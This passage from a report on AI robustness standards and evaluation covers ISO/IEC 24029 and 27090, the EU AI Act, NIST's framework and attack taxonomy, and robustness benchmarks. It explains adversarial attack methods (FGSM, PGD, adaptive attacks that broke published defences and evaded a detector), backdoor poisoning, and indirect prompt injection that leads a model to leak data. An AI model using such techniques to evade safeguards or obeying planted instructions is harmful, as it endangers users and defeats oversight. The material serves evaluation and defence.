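| Over 10,000 units | 330 | None change | None change |

A margin of 400 units is four standard deviations, so the chance that the noise changes even one of the 600 answers in the second row is at most about 2%. Accuracy under random noise is therefore almost certain to fall by no more than two points, to 93%, and the classifier passes. Under the deliberate search, only 330 images are still classified correctly, so accuracy falls by 62 points to 33%. The classifier fails, although no pixel changed by more than it did in the first test.

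Estimating the probability of a violation would not have revealed the problem. For an image with a margin of 5,000 units, the chance that random noise changes the answer is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰, which is below any critical probability a company might set, yet the deliberate search succeeds every time. Real networks are not simple sums, but an attacker can often combine many small effects in a similar way.

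Under the draft, the company would have to consider this classifier robust to random noise but not to adversarial changes. Both statements are correct. The danger is that the company shortens the first to "robust according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" in a sales brochure, or never runs the adversarial test.

### Two sentences on attacks

The draft mentions adversarial testing as one way to produce a performance drop, and ends with a separate two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness. In the first sentence, ISO/IEC suggests measuring how often the system misclassifies its inputs when an attacker may change each one up to a fixed maximum. The second lists ways to produce the changes, including the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which use the network's gradients to find harmful changes in one step and several steps, respectively. It also lists "Mechanistic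 Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis", which the draft does not explain.

For the classifier above, this misclassification rate would be 67%, counting the 50 images that were wrong from the start. The measure is reasonable, and researchers on image classifiers commonly use its complement, robust accuracy. But the clause doesn't help the tester choose the maximum. If the limit had been 0.04 units per pixel instead of one, the deliberate search would have moved the total by 400 units and changed only 20 answers. Accuracy would have been 93%, and the classifier would have passed.

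The clause also doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how long the search should run or whether the attack should take the system's defences into account. A search can find only some of the harmful inputs, so the measured rate is a minimum, and a weak attack makes the system look more robust than it is. A tester who runs a single step of FGSM and one who runs a long PGD search designed around the defences would both be following the clause.

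The clause also imposes no requirement, since it describes how adversarial robustness "can be measured" without using "shall" or setting a threshold. An organisation would have to test attacks only under its general duty to identify and evaluate risks to robustness, so whether it must do so depends largely on whether it lists attackers among those risks. Even then, the draft defines adversarial examples as inputs with slight perturbations, whereas the pirate in Gilmer and colleagues' copyright-filter example doesn't need to keep his changes slight.

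### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

A different subcommittee, SC 27, wrote ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. According to IsecT's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), it gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, including evasion, poisoned training data, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. The advice covers the possible consequences of each attack and how to detect and mitigate it. The guide's outline of the standard includes no metrics or pass marks. For measurement, the standard mainly offers a list of attacks to consider and an annex that maps them to life cycle stages and to the assets at risk. An evaluator could use the list to decide what to test and then use 24029-3 to measure the effect of altered inputs. Model theft and membership inference may have no effect of that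 kind to measure.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The choice of test will have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in employment or law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't specify the metrics or the appropriate level, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

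Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no maximum success rate for any of these attacks.

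These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that the Act lists, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request to support the AI Act, is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC adopted Part 1 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), but as a technical report it only gives background. CEN's *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, covers much the same attacks as Article 15.

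*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl et al., 2025) argues that general standards of this kind will leave providers without usable tests. To test robustness, a provider has to know which aspect of performance must remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the use case, the data and the model. A provider given only general principles has to make these choices itself, and may make them arbitrarily or choose whatever makes the test easiest to pass.

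Two published studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers ran six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths, and measured the attack success rate and the AUC before and after. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and measured how the AUC changed on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured a performance drop, so both studies would fit the general method in 24029. However, the tuberculosis study didn't test any attacks, and the kidney cancer study doesn't show whether the network works on patients in another country.

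The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, argues for general standards. It wants a few requirements that apply across sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary, and expects the general requirements to be clear enough for providers to choose suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain, but think they can hardly be both generic and sensitive to context. They point out that the Commission's formal request for standards asks for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. They propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for specific domains and a repository of recommended tests that providers can help to update.

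When they wrote, it was unclear how specific Part 3 would be. The December draft supports much of their criticism, since it directs providers to set and justify thresholds without specifying how strict these should be. However, a single threshold for all systems would make little sense, because the acceptable drop in performance for a tumour detector has no bearing on what is acceptable for a spam filter.

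But some parts of a robustness test do not depend on the use case. A general standard could require every tester to report random and deliberate changes separately, state the maximum perturbation and what the attacker knew, and design the attack around the system's defences. These requirements would apply whether the images show tumours or traffic signs, so the clause on attacks could be much more specific and still be general.

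## NIST's risk management framework and its taxonomy of attacks

NIST leaves even more to the organization than SC 42 does. The ISO documents supply formulas for metrics, and the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 names measures with pass-or-fail thresholds, though each organization chooses the threshold values. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has no such formulas. NIST wrote it under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as a guide to finding, measuring and dealing with the risks of any type of AI system in any sector.

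NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. An error rate gives neither directly. The malware detector from the first section misses 10% of malicious files whether those files show adverts or wipe disks, and whether there is one attacker or a thousand.

NIST expects a trustworthy AI system to have seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. A system can't be trustworthy without being valid and reliable. NIST also considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristics, so high accuracy can't make up for poor security.

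### Accuracy and security in the framework

Accuracy belongs to the first characteristic. NIST wants measures of accuracy to cover false positive and false negative rates, how people work with the system, and whether the results hold outside the training conditions. Accuracy figures should "always be paired with clearly defined and realistic test sets" that represent the expected use, along with details of the test method. A vendor who followed this advice could not simply advertise 98.9% accuracy. The false negative rate alone would reveal a detector that never flags anything, because it would be 100%.

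"Expected use" has the same weakness as the representative test data in TS 4213, because an attacker looks for uses that nobody expected. NIST partly covers unexpected uses under robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", including unanticipated ones. It warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension.

Attacks come under the third characteristic, "secure and resilient". NIST lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns. NIST would therefore treat an altered photograph that fools a classifier as a security problem, whereas ISO's quality model counts it against reliability. An accuracy test isn't enough for an evaluator who follows NIST, because the framework lists security as a separate characteristic to evaluate.

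Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something has gone wrong. If attackers evade the malware detector, a vendor who releases an update within a day is more resilient than one who needs six weeks, but the confusion matrix does not measure recovery time.

### The MEASURE function

NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organization sets policies and responsibilities. Under MAP, it works out what the system is for and what could go wrong. Under MEASURE, it tests and monitors the system, and under MANAGE, it decides how to respond to the results, including whether to deploy the system.

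MEASURE has 22 subcategories, each a sentence or two describing something the organization should achieve. The table lists the six that matter most for choosing metrics and assessing security, and its last column applies them to the malware detector.

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | Possible application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | Choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and document any risks that will go unmeasured | Start with missed malware, and record that nobody tested for poisoned training data |
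| 2.1 | Document the test sets, metrics and tools | Describe the 10,000 files and where they came from |
| 2.3 | Demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment | Use about 1% malware, if that is the share in practice |
| 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results generalize | State that all the files came from office computers |
| 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Measure recall on files altered to evade the detector |
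| 2.13 | Evaluate whether the metrics and test processes are effective | Check whether recall in testing predicted recall in use |

Subcategory 2.7 doesn't name any attacks, and its wording is weaker than that of its neighbours. An organization only has to evaluate security and document the result, whereas under 2.6 it should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. A detector that attackers evade every time would satisfy 2.7 if the organization documented the failure. The organization decides later, under MANAGE, whether that is acceptable, based on its own risk tolerance.

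Under subcategory 1.1, an organization that has identified attackers as a risk but hasn't tested for them should document that it hasn't. This is useful to a security reader, and TS 4213 has no equivalent recommendation. However, the organization has nothing to document if it never identified attackers as a risk.

NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggestions, which includes a list of questions that an organization can answer in its documentation. One question gives accuracy and AUC in brackets as examples of evaluation measures. Another is about what testing, "if any", the organization has done to find errors and limitations, with adversarial and stress testing as examples.

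### Why there are no formulas or pass marks

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It says that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context and use, and that there is no consensus yet on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It also warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed. Gaming is a particular problem in security, because if a standard fixed a public set of adversarial examples and a pass mark, developers could train their models on that set and pass without making the models any harder to attack.

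One objection is that results from different organizations can't be compared. NIST acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a developer's risk metrics may not match those of the company that deploys the system, and that the developer may not disclose its metrics.

Suppose one malware detector vendor reports an AUC of 0.98 on its own files, and another reports 85% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% on different files. Both have documented their test sets and metrics, in line with MEASURE 2.1. A buyer still can't tell which detector would miss more malware, because the first vendor gave no operating point and the test files differ.

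A common formula would solve only part of this problem. Suppose both vendors report recall under attack. The first detector gets 80% against files altered with a free tool, while the second gets 60% against a specialist who had a copy of it for a month. The second detector may well be the safer purchase. To compare them, a buyer needs results from tests where the attackers had the same access, skill and time.

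NIST can arrange this when it runs the tests itself. According to its *SI measurement and evaluation*, NIST has evaluated thousands of systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. It has since also set fixed measures in its tests of backdoored models, biometric systems and AI agents.

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in select areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The programme starts with models that process both images and text, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the test data secret stops developers from training on it, which makes the scores more comparable and harder to inflate. But a model could do well on unseen images and still fail on images that an attacker has altered.

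### The taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy can supply the threat model that 2.7 leaves out. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and on generative AI, such as chatbots. They set no pass marks, and they decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on the application. NIST (2025) planned to update the taxonomy annually.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker may have: disrupting other people's access to the system (an availability breakdown), making it produce the predictions the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or learning about its training data or inner workings (a privacy compromise).

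NIST's taxonomy then lists what the attacker may be able to control: part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it receives in use, or its source code. The attacker may also be able to submit queries and see the answers. One entry, the "label limit", is a restriction rather than a capability. For example, a malware author might upload files to a public site where a security vendor collects training samples, but have no say in how the vendor's analysts label them. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks.

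Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, using the same white-box, grey-box and black-box categories as Xiong and colleagues. A white-box attacker may know more than a real one would, but testing against one shows how the system performs in the worst case. They include adaptive attacks in this category. Black-box attacks are the most practical, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An ordinary customer of an online service could easily send that many.

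Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the developer's restrictions to put the model to harmful use. A user may do this through direct prompting. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material such as a web page or document, which the model then reads while performing a task for someone else. This is more serious if the model can read private files or use tools, because the planted instructions may lead it to leak data or take actions.

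Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Two evaluators who cite the same identifier mean the same kind of attack, though one may have run a much weaker version of it.

### What a confusion matrix on clean data would show

This table covers the case where a tester receives a finished classifier and runs it on correctly labelled data that no attacker has touched. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacks, and the last column follows from how each attack works.

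| Attack | What the attacker does | Visible in the matrix? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model performs badly in general | Yes, if the tester knows how well it should perform |
| Targeted poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model misjudges a few chosen inputs | Barely, and only if those inputs are in the test set |
| Backdoor poisoning | Trains the model to react to a trigger, then puts the trigger in an input | No, unless the test data contain the trigger |
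| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model's parameters | Only if the damage is general |
| Evasion | Alters inputs once the model is in use | No |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that use up time or energy | No |
| Membership inference, reconstruction, property inference | Queries the model to learn about its training data | No |
| Model extraction | Queries the model to learn about the model itself | No |

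Poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance is the easiest kind to see, but the tester still needs a baseline. A recall of 60% is alarming if the previous version reached 90%, but without a previous version the tester may mistake the poisoned model for a mediocre product.

The test labels also have to come from a source the attacker can't corrupt. If spammers have corrupted the labels a developer uses for both training and testing, a filter that lets their spam through will appear to be correct.

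Targeted poisoning is much harder to spot. The attacker may need just one particular file to get past the detector. That file probably isn't among the 10,000 test files, and if it is, misclassifying it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

For evasion and backdoors, the tester can keep the usual measures and add attacked inputs to the test, as Biggio and colleagues recommend. This doesn't work for privacy attacks, because a classifier can label every input correctly and still reveal whose records it was trained on. The tester has to attempt the attack and count how often it succeeds. For an energy-latency attack, the tester would need to measure running time or power use.

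For generative AI, a benchmark score often replaces the confusion matrix and has much the same gaps. A language model may answer 90% of exam questions correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in a web page, which the exam doesn't test.

### Weak tests and the cost of robustness

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may break them.

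Researchers have also repeatedly tested defences against attackers who were too weak. Vassilev and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors and work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got round 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. They conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should test it against strong adaptive attacks, not just a set of well-known ones.

Strong attacks can be mathematically simple. In one of their cases, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimization. A test that used only gradient-based attacks could have missed the attacks this detector actually faced. The count may be too low, since it excludes any adversarial pages that the detector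 confidently misclassified.

Vassilev and colleagues consider three types of defence promising. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and add the resulting examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. In randomized smoothing, the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which allows a guarantee for some inputs that small changes will not alter the answer. The third is formal verification, the approach in Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029. Verification takes a lot of computation, and the other two tend to lower accuracy on clean data.

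They describe this as an "inherent trade-off" between robustness and accuracy. One explanation they cite is that image models rely on patterns that help predict the label but that people don't look for. An attacker can change these patterns without a person noticing.

Suppose a classifier can rely on one feature that attackers can't change and that gives the right answer for 90% of inputs. It could instead rely on a hundred faint features that together give the right answer for 99% of inputs, but that attackers can change at will. Relying on the faint features would make the classifier more accurate but easier to attack.

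| Features the classifier relies on | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faint | 99% | 0% |
| Firm | 90% | 90% |

A buyer who goes by clean accuracy will choose the first classifier, which is defenceless. Including attacks in the test at a realistic rate may not change the choice. If attackers alter a share *q* of the inputs, the first classifier gets 99% × (1 − *q*) right, which stays above 90% until *q* reaches about 9%. Below that rate, the first classifier makes fewer mistakes overall, but an attacker who needs one particular input misjudged will succeed every time. The buyer has to look at the two columns separately and decide how much clean accuracy to give up.

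Calling the trade-off "inherent" may be too strong as a general description. In the example, it exists because no feature is both firm and 99% accurate, and a developer who found one would avoid it. Vassilev and colleagues write more cautiously elsewhere that adversarial training "usually" reduces accuracy on clean data. They also report trade-offs between robustness and fairness, so improving one property can worsen more than one of the others.

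The lead author has since argued for a more basic limit, which is that no set of guardrails can robustly enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If Vassilev is right, passing a test can never show that a system's guardrails are complete. But proving that some harmful prompt exists doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find it, which a security assessment has to estimate.

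### NIST's measurement documents of 2025 and 2026

NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the document closest to ISO's work. NIST plans to turn it into a full draft and submit it to the US committee that takes part in SC 42. NIST intends to summarize many current methods in an appendix but not to prescribe any, because "the field is developing too rapidly". The standard will therefore probably not settle which metrics to use, even if SC 42 adopts it.

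The outline separates two terms that people often confuse: verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A malware detector with a specified recall of 90% could pass verification but fail validation at a hospital whose attackers use unusual files. NIST also notes that people in AI use "red teaming" inconsistently, so the claim that someone has red-teamed a product means little without details. NIST does not consider formal verification generally achievable for large models, which limits how much the proofs in ISO/IEC 24029-2 can help with such models.

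TechNet (2025), a lobby group of technology executives, welcomed the decision not to mandate methods. Its members include leading AI developers, who would have to run any tests that NIST prescribed.

For language models, NIST has been more specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced draft guidelines, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. They come from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. (An executive order has since told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre now goes by the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

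The guidelines cover how to run a benchmark well, and NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. A similar guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, explicitly leaves out adversarial probing for vulnerabilities, even where testers could automate it.

A separate report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers the statistics. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalized accuracy, which is the expected accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample, its generalized accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the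 1,000 answers as independent would report ±2.5 points, which is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which here can estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. NIST illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that in many cases it quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The difficulty estimates might interest a security evaluator because they indicate where a model is weak. But generalized accuracy is still a forecast of performance on questions that were not chosen to make the model fail.

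Two other NIST projects go beyond benchmarks. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes a 2025 pilot that evaluated AI applications by annotating dialogues and giving testers questionnaires. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), which was open for comment until 6 October, proposes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments from a set of "Events" and "Tools". Because each assessment is customized, two organizations could follow the method faithfully and get results that cannot be compared.

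NIST's work on AI cybersecurity mostly concerns protective measures. A draft profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and a related project, COSAiS, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes plans for separate COSAiS guidelines on generative, predictive and agentic AI. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a security assessment framework for the AI it buys, and the law firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's guidance when doing so. Contractors might then have to follow NIST documents that are otherwise voluntary.

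NIST is revising its risk management framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction doesn't concern the measurement of accuracy or security, so by itself it gives no reason to change Measure 2.5 or 2.7.

In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. Such a profile might be a better place for common metrics than the general framework, because systems and attackers vary less within one sector than across all the framework's users.

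## Image classifiers: measuring accuracy under attack

Researchers who study image classifiers have come closer than most AI researchers to the consensus on measurement that NIST finds lacking in the field. They report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit. Since 2020 they have also had a standard set of attacks for computing robust accuracy.

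### The average of the worst cases

Let x be an image, y its correct label and ℓ(x, y) the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the classifier mislabels the image and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the data.

Ordinary error = E[ℓ(x, y)]

Adversarial error = E[max ℓ(x + δ, y)], with the maximum taken over every change δ that stays within the limit ε

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes training in these terms, with a smoother loss in place of the error. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on unaltered images, and adversarial training minimizes the loss under attack. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial error, or 33% for the pixel-adding classifier in the example on ISO/IEC 24029.

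The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and a robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without it. The most common budget, written ℓ∞ = 8/255, lets each colour value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or spread smaller ones across many.

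### One gradient step, or many

The maximum in the formula is hard to compute. A picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Even if each value could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be more than 10⁹²⁴ combinations to try.

Attackers therefore search with the gradient, which gives, for every colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

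x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xᵢ))

"Proj" is the projection. It takes any value that has moved outside the budget and sets it back to the limit.

For example, a single colour value might be 100, with a budget of 8 and a gradient that points upwards there. FGSM then tests only 108. If the classifier is wrong only between 103 and 105, FGSM misses the error, while PGD, moving in steps of 2 from 100, tests 104 and finds it. If the classifier is wrong only at 93, PGD will probably miss it too, unless it happens to start nearby.

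Every vulnerable image that an attack misses counts as robust, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. The usual terminology obscures this. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularizing the term "robust accuracy" and says they define it as accuracy under a PGD attack with fixed steps. Under that definition, two laboratories could correctly report different robust accuracies for the same model.

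### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues showed that measured accuracy under attack can be far higher than the true figure. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers all claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences worked by making the gradient useless, deliberately or by accident. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the developers had chosen.

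One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. The developers built an attack to get around this and measured 80% accuracy for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to classify images but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding, one of the two defences that withstood attack, kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack.

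Other defences added randomness, for instance by randomly resizing the image before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw is of little use for the next, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many draws.

The developers could have noticed that their full-access attack was failing. Adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model had reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything that one without it can, so the full-access attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples where a gradient search doesn't.

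They also object to limiting the attacker's computing power, for example to a few thousand steps. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model isn't more robust.

### Adaptive attacks that were not adaptive enough

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe how they got past the thirteen defences that NIST's taxonomy mentions, using only well-known techniques. They had chosen the defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas. Developers had often tested with an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning the attack to suit their own.

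The table shows some of the results from both studies. All five defences had a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | After the re-test | Re-tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
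| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

In k-winners-take-all, each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which recovered the loss's overall slope.

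A defence that detects attacks can fail in the same way. One of the thirteen defences added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the noise shifted the classifier's scores too much. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%, which is recall on attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until the classifier's scores for them matched those for an ordinary image from another class. The classifier mislabelled every altered image and the detection rate was 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejected harmless images.

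Another defence used so much randomness that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original tests were good enough, and they don't claim that all these ideas are worthless. They conclude that no fixed attack would have been sufficient, because an adaptive attack always needs tuning to the defence. This need for tuning is a serious problem for any standards body that wants a repeatable test.

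### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and one, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This makes a large difference when attacks succeed on different images. If one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone but 50% under the two combined.

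Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a public leaderboard. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it generally excludes models with random components or an optimization loop, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. The organizers call adaptive tests "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardize, and hope that a fixed test will be accurate enough on the simpler models they accept. The leaderboard therefore generally can't help a buyer whose vendor randomizes its inputs.

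In early April 2026 RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, as well as one ordinary model. Four of the 99 show how little clean accuracy has to do with robust accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularization (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Best on the leaderboard (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
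| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |

The first three models differ by about one percentage point in clean accuracy, so the confusion matrix from an ordinary test would show little difference between them.

Even the best model is far from secure, since the attacks change its answer on 21% of the images it initially classifies correctly. The formula also uses the worst-case change to each image but averages over the images, while a real attacker may be able to choose the image too. An attacker with five suitable photographs, as varied as the test images, has a 78% chance (1 − 0.7371⁵) of being able to get at least one misclassified.

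Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the leaderboard allows perturbations only half as large (4/255). The 30 robust models there average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Ordinary models with the same architectures are about 8.5 points more accurate on clean images. Bunzel wants developers to report this gap, because a robust model with 84% clean accuracy might be two points or ten points below its ordinary counterpart.

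### How reliable is the fixed test?

RobustBench also publishes the best known robust accuracy for each model, including results from adaptive attacks. This is usually the same as the AutoAttack figure or very close to it, and it is more than one percentage point lower for only four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models. The gap may be small only because nobody has designed an attack for most of the others.

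The corrections that do exist are worrying. On the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, four entries come from adding a component to an existing robust model:

| Existing model and its robust accuracy | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best CIFAR-10 model, 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021), 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
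| Best CIFAR-100 model, 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement, but a stronger attack then showed the model to be slightly worse than before. For the third entry, that attack used adversarial examples made on the existing model. The existing models might also lose a point or two to an attack designed for them. But a fixed test encourages such additions, because a developer can raise the score by making the model harder for AutoAttack's four attacks to fool. The uncorrected figures are also still cited. In 2026, Bunzel ranked the first of these entries as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

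AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but researchers don't always run it in full. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks and uses a quarter of the test images. It reports scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, a difference that matters because the top two CIFAR-10 models are 0.6 points apart.

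*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses weaker attacks than AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. The paper also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. But detectability helps only a defender who runs a detector, and Tramèr and colleagues showed how an attacker can evade one.

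*Auto-ART* describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". One of its examples is TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training that hides the model's gradients under certain settings. A tester therefore can't assume that a model is easy to attack properly just because its developers used a respected training method.

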